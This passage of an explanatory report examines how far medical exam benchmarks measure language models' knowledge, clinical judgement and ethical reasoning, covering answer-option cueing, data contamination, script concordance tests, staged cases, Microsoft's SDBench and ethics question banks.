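Another way to measure cueing is to keep the other options but remove the correct one, as Wen and colleagues did, so that a model can't rely on recognising a familiar answer. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers" in 100 MedQA questions.

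This change can leave a question without a clearly correct answer. Without "compression ultrasound" among the options in the calf question, a doctor could argue that the D-dimer is the best test left. A clinician therefore checked every altered question, and the test used only the 68 in which the clinician confirmed that "None of the other answers" was correct.

Cocchieri and colleagues made the same change across their question sets, and Lasik and colleagues made it on Polish licensing and specialist exams. The Polish results in the table come from the English version of the final exam for medical graduates.

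| Model | Study | Original questions | Right option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Bedi and colleagues | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | Bedi and colleagues | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | Bedi and colleagues | 85.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Bedi and colleagues | 80.9% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Cocchieri and colleagues | 83.1% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Cocchieri and colleagues | 94.4% | 72.4% |
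| Llama 3.3 70B | Lasik and colleagues | 82.6% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Lasik and colleagues | 89.0% | 57.0% |

Llama 3.3 70B did about equally badly in the two MedQA studies, and much worse in the Polish study by Lasik and colleagues. A likely reason is that the Polish study allowed models to give only an answer letter, while the other two told Llama to work through the question step by step. Reasoning seems to help a good deal. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models in the Bedi study built to reason at length, also had the smallest losses.

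Bedi and colleagues conclude that models depend on familiar answer patterns and are more brittle than their scores suggest. Part of the drop has a less damning explanation. Nearly every exam question a model has read had a right answer among its options, so the model may have learned that "none of these" is rarely correct. MedGemma 4B scored 4.7% on the altered MedQA questions in *ReMedQA*, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have been avoiding the new option. MediPhi, a small medical model from Microsoft, apparently favoured that option on the Polish-language final exam, where its score rose from 33.5% to 61.0% when "none" became the correct answer. Both results reflect how the models treat the "none" option more than what they know about medicine.

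The same change dominates the main finding of *ReMedQA*, which is about consistency. Cocchieri and colleagues put each question to a model in seven forms. These were the original, the free-answer version and five variations on the options:

- the right answer always in position D
- no letters beside the options
- Roman numerals instead of letters
- an instruction to pick the three wrong options
- "None of the provided options" in place of the right answer

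GPT-5-mini averaged 90.6% on the original questions but was right in all seven forms of a question only 58.0% of the time. The second figure is low partly because it can't exceed the model's score on the hardest form, the one with the right option missing, where GPT-5-mini averaged 64.1%. Leaving that form out raises its all-correct score to 72.4%. Cocchieri and colleagues also ran each form once, with some randomness in the reasoning models' answers, so those models might have changed a few answers even if they had seen the identical question twice.

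Lasik and colleagues also removed another kind of clue from the Polish exams. Many of the exams' questions list numbered statements and offer combinations such as "1, 3 and 5". A candidate who knows that statement 3 is false can cross out every combination that contains it. The researchers deleted the combinations and asked for the full set of true statements. In a smaller group of questions, they deleted options such as "C and D are correct" and asked for every right answer.

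Averaged over these two changes and the "none" replacement, the score of Qwen3.5 122B, the best of 21 models, fell by about 28 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones. By the guessing formula for five options, luck accounts for about 6 of those points. On the final medical exam in Polish, the model's score fell from 84.0% to 62.8% when it had to list the true statements itself. Only part of that drop comes from losing the cues in the answer options, because the altered questions also require more knowledge: misjudging a single statement now loses the whole mark.

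In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft removed the images from medical questions and found that leading models often still chose the right option. They also replaced some images with ones that fitted a wrong option, leaving the text and options unchanged. A model that reads the image should switch to that option, but accuracy fell sharply. This suggests that the models had been getting part of their score from the text and options, even on questions that appeared to test image reading.

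Most of these experiments tested older models. Bedi and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, and the newest model in *ReMedQA* came out in August 2025. Lasik and colleagues included Qwen3.5, from early 2026, but none of the flagship commercial models. Only the experiment that removed the options used models from the summer of 2026, and it left out the strongest systems from Anthropic and Google. The losses in the "none" experiments may well be smaller for current models, given how much reasoning reduced them in 2025.

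### An exam about an organ that doesn't exist

All the experiments so far mix the effect of cueing with that of real medical knowledge. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) ruled out such knowledge by testing models on a fictional organ, the Glianorex. A physician invented the organ and outlined its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the outline into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote four-option questions on it, 488 in all. The researchers then gave the questions to models that had not seen the textbooks.

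Nobody can know anything about the Glianorex without reading about it. Two physicians answered 100 of the questions and each scored 27%, about what guessing would give. The models averaged 64%.

The organ doesn't exist, so the models couldn't have known any facts about it. Yet putting 64% into the guessing formula gives k = 52%, which would mean they knew about half. The formula counts everything beyond blind luck as knowledge, so it can't distinguish knowledge from good guessing. The same objection applies to the 76.4% figure for the twelve models in the first table.

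Griot and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 with parts of the question missing. It scored 70.1% on the full questions and 46.5% when it saw only the answer options. The options alone therefore raised its score more than 20 points above chance, and the question text added about 24 more. The researchers also read some of the model's written reasoning. Sometimes the model drew on real medicine, for instance by assuming that an autoimmune disease of the Glianorex would behave like other autoimmune diseases. At other times it used exam technique. In one explanation, it wrote that "highly specific answers" are often correct in exams when the other choices are generic.

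The physicians could have used the same tricks, but they said they had resorted to guessing. Some of the gap may reflect a difference in effort, since the physicians had little reason to search for clues in questions about a made-up gland.

A more serious weakness is that language models wrote the questions. They may have left clues in the right answers that another language model would pick up, and GPT-4 Turbo took an exam it had partly written. Real exam boards train their writers to avoid such clues. Glianorex shows that models can score well above chance without the relevant knowledge, but the 64% score can't be applied to a professionally written exam.

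The answer options in real exams do give away some information, however. When Cocchieri and colleagues removed the questions from MedQA and left only the options, GPT-5-mini scored 44.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B both scored about 39%. They attribute these scores to superficial cues such as overlapping words. That is probably part of the explanation, but medical knowledge can also help. A doctor who saw only the calf question's options, "X-ray of the lower leg", "compression ultrasound of the leg veins", "D-dimer blood test" and "CT scan of the arteries in the chest", could work out that the patient probably had a suspected clot and that ultrasound was the likely answer. A high score from the options alone therefore shows a fault in the exam, but it doesn't prove that the candidate lacks medical knowledge.

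### Have the models seen the questions before?

A more worrying reason a model might be able to answer from the options alone is that it has memorised the question. MedQA has been online since 2020, and developers rarely publish their exact training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of memorisation in how the models behave.

Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model the four options and asked it to write the question they came from. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the model's question tested the same thing as the original. The two best models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, succeeded 26.8% and 25.9% of the time, and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, succeeded 9.3% of the time.

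Several results are consistent with memory raising the scores. The models that rebuilt the most questions tended to score highest on the exam, with a correlation of 0.87. Models were right on 88.4% of the questions they could rebuild and 81.0% of those they couldn't. Without the answer options, the gap nearly doubled, with models right on 62.9% and 48.4%.

Memory can't directly account for most of the marks, though, if being able to rebuild a question is a fair sign of having memorised it. Depending on the model, the models rebuilt and correctly answered 7% to 25% of the questions, and correctly answered another 56% to 71% that they couldn't rebuild. Their accuracy on the questions they couldn't rebuild was close to their overall scores.

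Models may also be able to rebuild a question without remembering it. The question about the calf can almost be guessed from its options alone. In two separate runs, Claude Opus 5.5 inspected 120 successful reconstructions and each time judged that 107 followed from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. Neither run found a reconstruction that contained a distinctive detail from the original question. This check is weaker than it sounds, because the instructions had told the models not to invent patient details.

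A second check tested whether the models had memorised the questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave the models the first half of each of 180 questions and asked them to finish the text. In half the attempts they also named the dataset the question came from, which should help a model that had memorised it. Naming the dataset made no difference on average. The models came close to the original wording in only 10 of 2,160 attempts with the dataset named and 4 of 2,160 without it.

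The accuracy gap could also arise simply because some questions are easier both to answer and to rebuild. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested this by comparing different models on the same question, and found that models that could rebuild it were no more likely to answer it correctly than models that couldn't.

None of this rules out contamination. A model might have learned which answer goes with a case without being able to reconstruct the case from the four options. It might also have read a paraphrased discussion of the question, which would help it answer the question but not reproduce the exact text.

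Models score lower without the options, which is some evidence that they don't answer mainly from memory. A model that had memorised the answer "ultrasound" would still give it without seeing the options. Memorising only the letter is also an unlikely explanation, since Wen and colleagues found that larger models mostly kept their answers when the options were reordered. But this argument is weaker when the drop is small, and in *ReMedQA* the drop was close to zero for the GPT-OSS models.

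Lasik and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing exams from different years. They used a quiz that tests whether a model can pick out a question's original wording from altered copies. If the quiz were detecting real exposure, its contamination estimates should have been much lower for the 2026 exams than for the 2015 exams, which had been available for over a decade. The estimates did not show this drop, and for Qwen3.5 35B they were about 9% for 2015 and 10% for 2026, which looks more like background error than memory. The same models still lost many points when the format changed, so memorisation is unlikely to explain those losses.

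The evidence therefore suggests that contamination has a modest effect. It probably adds some marks on the old public question sets, but it can't easily explain most of the scores, especially since models also do well on exams that teachers wrote for their own courses.

The most direct remedy is to keep writing new questions, which can't have been in a model's training data. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedEvalArena, a benchmark that researchers can regenerate, and tested six leading models on it in a round-robin format. If language models write the questions, though, the Glianorex problem returns, because the questions may contain patterns that other models recognise. Clinicians would have to check them for giveaways, which is slow and expensive.

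## Can a question with one right answer test clinical judgement?

Clinical judgement is the ability to make sound decisions about a patient when the facts are incomplete and the right course isn't obvious. It has four main parts: choosing what to find out next, revising a belief when new facts arrive, weighing options when none is clearly best, and knowing when not to test, treat or draw a firm conclusion.

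The woman with the swollen calf needs all four from her doctor. The doctor has to think to ask about recent operations. If she mentions an earlier clot, the doctor should become more confident that this is another one. If nobody can scan her leg until tomorrow, the doctor has to decide whether to start a blood thinner tonight, given that she had major surgery three weeks ago and could bleed. The doctor should also leave out the chest CT, because her breathing and pulse are normal and the scan would expose her to radiation for little benefit.

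*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes medical reasoning as a cycle. A doctor thinks of possible explanations, works out what each would predict, and checks those predictions against the evidence, usually several times. This cycle covers the first two parts of judgement well. The other two are more about what to do than what to believe, and doctors who agree on the diagnosis can still differ on them.

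### What a single question can reach

As the calf question showed, a vignette does most of the first part for the candidate, who then only has to choose from a few listed tests.

Revising beliefs suits the format better, since the right answer can sometimes be calculated. Suppose the D-dimer blood test comes back normal in 5% of people who have a clot and 40% of people who don't. Of 100 patients like this woman, who has a 60% chance of a clot, 60 would have one. Three of those 60 would get a normal result, and so would 16 of the 40 without clots. That means 3 of the 19 patients with a normal result, or 16%, would have a clot, which is far too many to send home. If the chance had been 5% to begin with, a normal result would have lowered it to below 1%. A candidate who rejects the D-dimer for this reason has shown clinical judgement on a multiple-choice question.

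Examiners can also test restraint by writing a question whose correct answer is "no further testing". Vignettes also seem to require more than recall. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 study using an exam on prenatal diagnosis, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every matching question right. On the vignettes, even the best model was up to 25 percentage points behind a chief physician. The study compared the models with only one such physician, so the size of the gap means little, but the models' scores also fell when they had to combine several findings.

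The format is weakest on the third part. A single-best-answer question needs a correct answer that experts accept. If half of them would give this woman a blood thinner tonight and half would wait for the scan, the question can't go in the exam. So question writers have to leave out many of the situations where doctors rely most on judgement.

### Marking against experts who disagree

The script concordance test, which medical educators have used for decades, includes those situations. A "script" is the pattern of features a doctor associates with a disease. Each question gives a short case and a possible diagnosis or plan, then adds one new fact. The candidate rates how that fact affects the diagnosis or plan, typically on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

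Instead of using an answer key, a panel of experts answers the same question, and the candidate's credit is the number of experts who chose the candidate's answer divided by the number who chose the most popular one. Suppose the calf patient's doctor suspects a clot and then learns that the patient had one in the other leg ten years ago. Of ten experts, six choose +1, three choose 0 because a clot was already likely, and one chooses +2.

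| Candidate's answer | Experts who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 or −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| +1 | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| +2 | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues gave models a test of this kind and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes 750 questions from ten collections in several countries. Nine of the collections had not been released before, so most of the test was probably not in the models' training data. The researchers compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors in charge of patients).

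PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the ten models in the published version, with 67.8%. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, o1-preview 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The better models matched or beat students on several of the exams but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* puts them at the level of first- or second-year medical students.

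These scores look worse than they are if we read them like exam marks. In the example above, a doctor who thinks exactly as the panel does would choose +1 six times in ten, 0 three times and +2 once. The average credit would be

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.77.

Experts lose marks just for disagreeing with each other, so o3's score of 67.8% doesn't mean it got a third of the questions wrong. The score is informative only when compared with the scores of people who took the same test.

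McCoy and colleagues also found that the models gave too many extreme answers, especially the models built to reason at length, and they interpret this as overconfidence. The scoring penalises this heavily. A candidate who answers +2 in the example has the direction right but gets 0.17, while one who answers 0 to every question without reading it gets 0.5. Doctors learn from colleagues how strong "much more likely" is meant to be, and models may not, which might explain part of their lost marks. Medical educators have long argued over whether the test rewards a cautious answering style as much as good reasoning.

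When the new fact was irrelevant, the right response was to leave the belief unchanged, but The Gateway reports that the models treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. ICT&health's *Study* (2025) adds that they tended to construct a justification for the detail instead of dismissing it. The exams themselves may be one cause, because vignettes contain little irrelevant detail. A model trained on thousands of them could learn to treat every fact as relevant, although most details in a real medical record are not.

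PcMED Project suggests that training a model to reason step by step could make it less flexible under uncertainty. o1-preview did score below GPT-4o, the reverse of their usual order on medical benchmarks. But o3, also a reasoning model, came first, so this kind of training can't be the whole explanation. All the named models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

A deeper objection is that where a new fact has a measurable effect, most of the panel can still be wrong about it. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used measured probabilities as the standard instead. They asked o1-preview to estimate the chance of a disease before and after a test in five primary care cases, and compared its estimates with those of 553 practitioners. The model did about as well as GPT-4, but on a stress test for heart disease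 its estimates were closer to the scientific reference range than those of GPT-4 or the practitioners. A model that followed the evidence on that question could lose marks on a script concordance test for disagreeing with doctors.

### Cases that unfold in stages

A test can also get closer to judgement by revealing a case gradually and asking questions at each stage. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, the Mass General Brigham study of 21 models, using 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They asked each model first for a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms), then about tests, the final diagnosis and management. Most questions had several correct options, and the model had to name all of them.

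News reports of this study usually say that the models failed the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time and got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time. These figures appear to come from different scoring methods. The failure rate counts an answer as failed unless it includes every correct option and no incorrect one. The 90% figure, from Mass General Brigham, fits the more lenient average accuracy, which gives partial credit. Peter Attia MD, a health website, gives the lenient figure for the differential diagnosis, and HealthDay (2026) gives the strict one for the final diagnosis, so the two diagnoses can be compared under either method.

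| Scoring | Differential diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, with partial credit | about 75% | over 90% |
| Completely correct answers | under 20% | over 60% |

The models were worse at the differential diagnosis by either measure. But strict scoring is harsher on the differential, because a patient usually has several possible diagnoses and only one final one, which leaves more chances for error. If a model judged each of six options correctly 75% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all six right only 18% of the time (0.75 to the sixth power). Strict scoring also treats missing one unlikely condition the same as missing a heart attack.

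Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas clinicians keep other possibilities open. No clinicians took the test, so the data can't support the claim about them. It is also unclear how much of the models' weakness would remain under their usual settings, because the researchers switched off optional reasoning wherever they could, and models with built-in reasoning did better overall.

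To summarise each model, the researchers introduced a score called PrIME-LLM. They plotted a model's accuracy in five areas (the four stages plus a miscellaneous group) on the spokes of a radar chart, joined the points, and divided the area inside by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies around the chart are *a*₁ to *a*₅, this works out as

PrIME-LLM = (*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5.

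The score is meant to reward balance, and Rao and colleagues point out that it separates models more widely than average accuracy does. PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4, while average accuracies ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Most of the extra spread comes from the formula, which gives the square of a model's accuracy when the model is equally accurate in every area. Squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81. The two measures ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

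The formula doesn't always reward balance, either. A model with 80% in every area scores 0.64. A model with 50% in two areas and 100% in the other three has the same average, but it scores 0.65 if the two weak areas are neighbours and 0.60 if they aren't. The score therefore depends partly on the order of the areas around the chart, and a hospital would learn more from the five separate accuracies.

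### How small errors add up

A doctor treating the patient with calf symptoms has to suspect a clot, order the right scan, choose the right drug, set the right dose and arrange the right follow-up. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time at each of these five steps, and its errors are independent. Its chance of getting the whole case right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, but its score would still be 90% if each step were marked as a separate question.

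Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, measured this effect on the Chinese licensing exam. They used 189 cases with two to four questions each, 473 questions in all. A case counted as passed only if the model answered every question correctly. They also calculated the pass rate expected if errors within a case were independent.

| Model | Questions correct | Cases fully correct | Expected cases fully correct |
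|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

Question scores overstate how well the models handle whole patients. GPT-4o answered about five in six questions correctly but made at least one mistake in a third of the cases. The gap is wider for small models. The smallest version of Qwen2.5 answered 74.4% of the questions correctly but got through only 48.1% of the cases without a mistake.

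Cha and colleagues report that the models show a "substantial performance decline" on interdependent questions. The last column of the table suggests that this is because a pass requires every answer to be correct. The observed pass rates are close to the product of the individual question scores, and three of the four are slightly higher. The study also couldn't have shown a model losing track of a case, because the researchers put each question in a separate conversation, so earlier answers did not carry over.

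A doctor's early decisions affect the care that follows. If a doctor mistakes a blood clot in the calf for a pulled muscle, the patient will probably never get the scan or the blood thinner, so one early error can undermine every later step. But a doctor who sees the leg getting worse can reconsider. A fixed set of exam questions includes neither the effects of an earlier error nor the chance to correct it.

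Nobody gave the cases to human candidates, and doctors would also get a smaller share of whole cases right than of single questions. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. A model that is right 97% of the time, the level of the best current MedQA scores, would get five independent steps right in 86% of cases. That is much better than 59%, but the model would still make an error in about one case in seven.

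### Where models outdo doctors

The models look weak on judgement in the staged cases and the script concordance test. But there is also strong evidence to the contrary, some of it from harder tests with better comparisons with humans.

In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues ran six experiments on OpenAI's o1 models. One experiment used 143 clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, difficult cases that a doctor works through in front of colleagues. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the published version reports that o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%. The list included the correct diagnosis or a near miss in 97.9% of cases. The model had to write its own answers instead of choosing from options, but the facts of each case were laid out for it in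 advance.

The most relevant experiment used records of real patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The model and two attending physicians each gave a differential diagnosis at three points in a patient's stay, and two other physicians marked the lists without knowing which were the model's. They could rarely tell. The preprint gives the share of 79 cases in which each had the exact diagnosis or one very close to it:

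| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model and the physicians all did worse with less information. Rao and colleagues found the same for their models, but their study couldn't show that doctors get worse too. In this study, the model's lead over the better physician was largest at triage, at about 11 points, and shrank to 4 by admission. That doesn't fit well with the idea that models fall behind doctors when a case is still uncertain early on.

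The published study, which M3 Global Research says used the charts of 76 emergency patients, has similar results. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives 67% for the model and 55% for physicians, a difference of about nine patients. The comparison is also narrow because it includes only two physicians at one hospital. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors mostly decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where the patient should go next. Doctors often don't need the exact diagnosis to make these decisions well.

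Their management experiment comes closer to those decisions. It used five cases based on real patients and asked open questions about what to do next, with answers scored on rubrics developed by 25 experts. o1-preview's median score was 86% in the preprint and 89% in the published version. In an earlier study of the same cases, doctors scored 34% using ordinary references and 41% using GPT-4.

That gap is large enough to raise doubts about the scoring. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique that also appeared as an online letter at *Science*, allenlimd argues that the rubric mostly measures how much an answer lists. It adds up points across 22 items and deducts none for unnecessary or wrong tests. A similar rubric for the calf patient might give points for the ultrasound, the blood thinner, a kidney test and a follow-up visit. A doctor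 who wrote "scan tonight, treat if positive" would earn one or two of those points, while a model that suggested thirty things, including the pointless chest CT, could earn them all.

This objection is right that the rubric can't show whether a candidate knows when to hold back, because holding back never earns a point. But the objection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since GPT-4 also tends to give long answers and scored only 42% on the same cases. A better test would subtract points for harmful or wasteful suggestions, or limit the number of actions a candidate could take.

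The other experiments are more mixed than the word "superhuman" in the preprint's title suggests. On 20 teaching cases, o1-preview got a perfect mark for presenting its reasoning 78 times out of 80, compared with 28 out of 80 for attending physicians. That gap may partly reflect how much doctors bother to write down. At triage, the model listed a median of 92% of the dangerous "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which wasn't significantly better than the doctors' result. On six older diagnostic cases that were never publicly released, it scored 97%, compared with 74% for doctors using ordinary references, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

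### Letting the candidate choose the tests

In all of these experiments, somebody else decided what information the model would get, whereas in Microsoft's sequential diagnosis benchmark, SDBench, the candidate decides what to ask for. SDBench is the closest of these tests to the full definition of clinical judgement, at least for diagnosis.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built a benchmark from 304 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases. The candidate, human or machine, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. At each turn it can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and releases a finding only if the candidate asks for it. The candidate has to name the test it wants, so asking for "blood work" isn't enough.

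In pilot runs, candidates often asked for results that the published case didn't contain, and they could tell from the gatekeeper's reply, "Not Available", that they were off track. The researchers therefore had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result consistent with the rest of the case. This could leak information more subtly, because the gatekeeper had access to the diagnosis. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as potentially problematic and decided that none had given the diagnosis away.

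A model judge then scored the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct. Below that cutoff, an incomplete diagnosis would change the patient's treatment. Each visit also costs $300, and each test has a price estimated from an American health system's price list. A candidate that orders every test will probably find the answer but spend a lot of money.

MAI-DxO, the system that Nori and colleagues tested on the benchmark, organises how a model works through a case. One model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses, the second picks the tests that would best tell them apart, and the third argues against the favourite. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the others for consistency. They debate before each step. The preprint reports these results:

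| Candidate | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

On its own, o3 was nearly four times as accurate as the physicians, but it ordered too many tests. The five-doctor arrangement kept the accuracy and cut the cost by more than two thirds. The model already had the diagnostic knowledge, and a set of instructions corrected much of the excessive testing. An exam score would not have shown the excess or the improvement. Across models from several companies, the arrangement raised accuracy by an average of 11 points.

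*Science* published a peer-reviewed version on October 22, 2026, with a fairer comparison. The Korean news report *Better than a doctor* (Park, 2026) says that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, compared with 22% for physicians without reference materials and 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. On a second set of cases, from American emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

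So access to references explains some of the original gap, but not most of it. The choice of physicians also limits the comparison, though its effect is harder to measure. They were internists and general practitioners, and Park cites the technology site TechCrunch's observation that hospitals give cases this difficult to specialists or teams. A family doctor who suspected one of these diseases would refer the patient, which can be excellent judgement, but SDBench doesn't allow referrals. This is less of a problem with the emergency cases, since they weren't chosen as puzzles for a medical journal. The gap on those cases is narrower but still large.

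The simulation leaves out some of what makes clinical judgement difficult. The gatekeeper answers in clinical language, so the candidate never has to get a clear account from a frightened patient. Delay does no harm, no test causes a complication, and nobody follows the patient afterwards. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study didn't establish any effect on patients' outcomes.

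SDBench still marks the candidate against one right answer per case. A single right answer is therefore less of an obstacle to testing clinical judgement than critics of exam questions sometimes suggest, as long as the candidate has to work out how to reach it and is charged for unnecessary steps. But every case in the main set ends in a diagnosis notable enough for a medical journal to publish, so a candidate never gets credit for concluding that a patient is fine and should go home. A system that is very good at finding rare diseases might also diagnose them in people who don't have them, and these cases can't show how often that would happen.

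Dominic King, the physician who heads Microsoft AI's health unit, said in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." His team and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will next test the system on triage in emergency waiting rooms, where some patients will turn out to have nothing seriously wrong with them.

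## Can a written exam test ethical decision-making?

Suppose the scan confirms that the woman with the swollen calf has a clot. Her doctor recommends a blood thinner, and she refuses because her brother nearly bled to death on one. The diagnosis and the usual treatment are clear, but the doctor now has an ethical decision to make.

Doctors often discuss such decisions in terms of four principles, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress popularised in 1979. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PrinciplismQA*, define them roughly like this:

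- **Autonomy:** respecting a patient's right to make informed decisions, including the decision to refuse treatment
- **Beneficence:** acting in the patient's best interest
- **Nonmaleficence:** avoiding unnecessary harm
- **Justice:** treating patients equally and sharing out care fairly

In this case, autonomy favours accepting her refusal. Beneficence favours trying to change her mind, because part of the clot could break off and block a vessel in her lungs. Nonmaleficence supports either choice, since the clot and the drug could each kill her.

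The four principles have no fixed order of importance. *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions* explains that each one binds a doctor unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger obligation. The doctor has to work out what each principle requires in the case and then balance them. Critics object that the principles leave out other values and may not be universal. For an examiner, the lack of a ranking is the bigger problem, because two doctors can both apply the principles properly and reach different decisions.

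An exam could try to test at least three abilities. One is knowing the rules about consent, confidentiality and capacity (a patient's ability to make the decision). Another is reasoning about a conflict between principles when the rules don't settle it. The last is acting well, which here means noticing that the patient is frightened, taking time to talk while other patients wait, and not exaggerating the danger to get her to agree.

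### What an ethics question rewards

An exam question about this patient might look like this:

> A 68-year-old woman has a blood clot in her left calf. Her doctor recommends a blood thinner. She says, "My brother almost died on that stuff. I'm not taking it." She is alert and thinking clearly. Which of the following is the most appropriate next step?
>
> A. Start the drug, because an untreated clot could kill her
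> B. Ask her son to give consent on her behalf
> C. Ask about her brother and explain the risks of each choice
> D. Record her refusal and send her home

The correct answer is C. Option A breaks the rule that a patient with capacity can refuse treatment, and B gives her son a power he doesn't have while she can decide for herself. Option D accepts her refusal before anybody has checked that she understands what could happen. Candidates can eliminate A and B if they know the law on consent, but even without knowing any law they might choose C by guessing that examiners like the option where the doctor talks to the patient.

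The question stops before the difficult part. If the patient still refuses after a good explanation, the doctor has to decide how hard to press her, whether to suggest involving her brother, and when persuasion becomes bullying. Experts would disagree about some of this, so the exam leaves it out.

An official USMLE example question has the same limitation. A man with end-stage pancreatic cancer will die within hours unless doctors put him on a ventilator, and he is too confused to decide. His wife says he recently told her he would never want one, but they never completed the paperwork, and his daughter insists on ventilation. The usual American rule is to follow the patient's wishes as far as anyone knows them, which favours the wife's account. In a real intensive care unit, the doctor would also have to judge whether that account is reliable and decide what to say to the daughter.

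Models do fairly well on questions like these. *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios* (2026), the source of the ventilator example, reports results on 200 ethical and legal questions from commercial question banks, 130 for medical students and 70 for trainee orthopaedic surgeons. GPT-4o got 70% right and Claude Sonnet 4 got 89%, compared with an average of about 71% for human users. The comparison is rough because the question banks don't publish how they calculate the human average. The researchers also note that nobody has validated these questions as measures of ethical reasoning.

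The models answered each question three times, and the majority answer counted. On the student questions, GPT-4o gave different answers to the same question 21% of the time and Claude 12%. Some of their marks therefore depended on luck, even though every question had a set correct answer.

Hong and colleagues tested whether models that know ethics can also reason about it. They wrote 2,182 multiple-choice questions from medical ethics textbooks and took 1,466 open dilemmas from case discussions in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*. A model graded the open answers using rubrics that experts had checked, giving full or half credit for each consideration an answer covered.

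| Model | Multiple-choice questions | Open dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 74.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.7% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.5% | 40.1% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that knowledge doesn't guarantee good ethical reasoning. The comparison between models supports this better than the drop from multiple-choice to dilemma scores does, because a percentage of exam questions and a percentage of rubric points aren't on the same scale. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 70B are level on the multiple-choice questions but 11 points apart on the dilemmas, a difference the multiple-choice exam alone would not have shown. However, a model can earn rubric points for mentioning autonomy without giving it any weight.

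### Ranking what a doctor should do

Situational judgement tests describe a problem at work, such as a colleague who arrives smelling of alcohol, and ask candidates to rank several responses or pick the best few, rather than choose a single best answer. Experts agree on the preferred answers in advance, and candidates usually get partial credit for coming close. Like script concordance tests, these tests measure agreement with experts.

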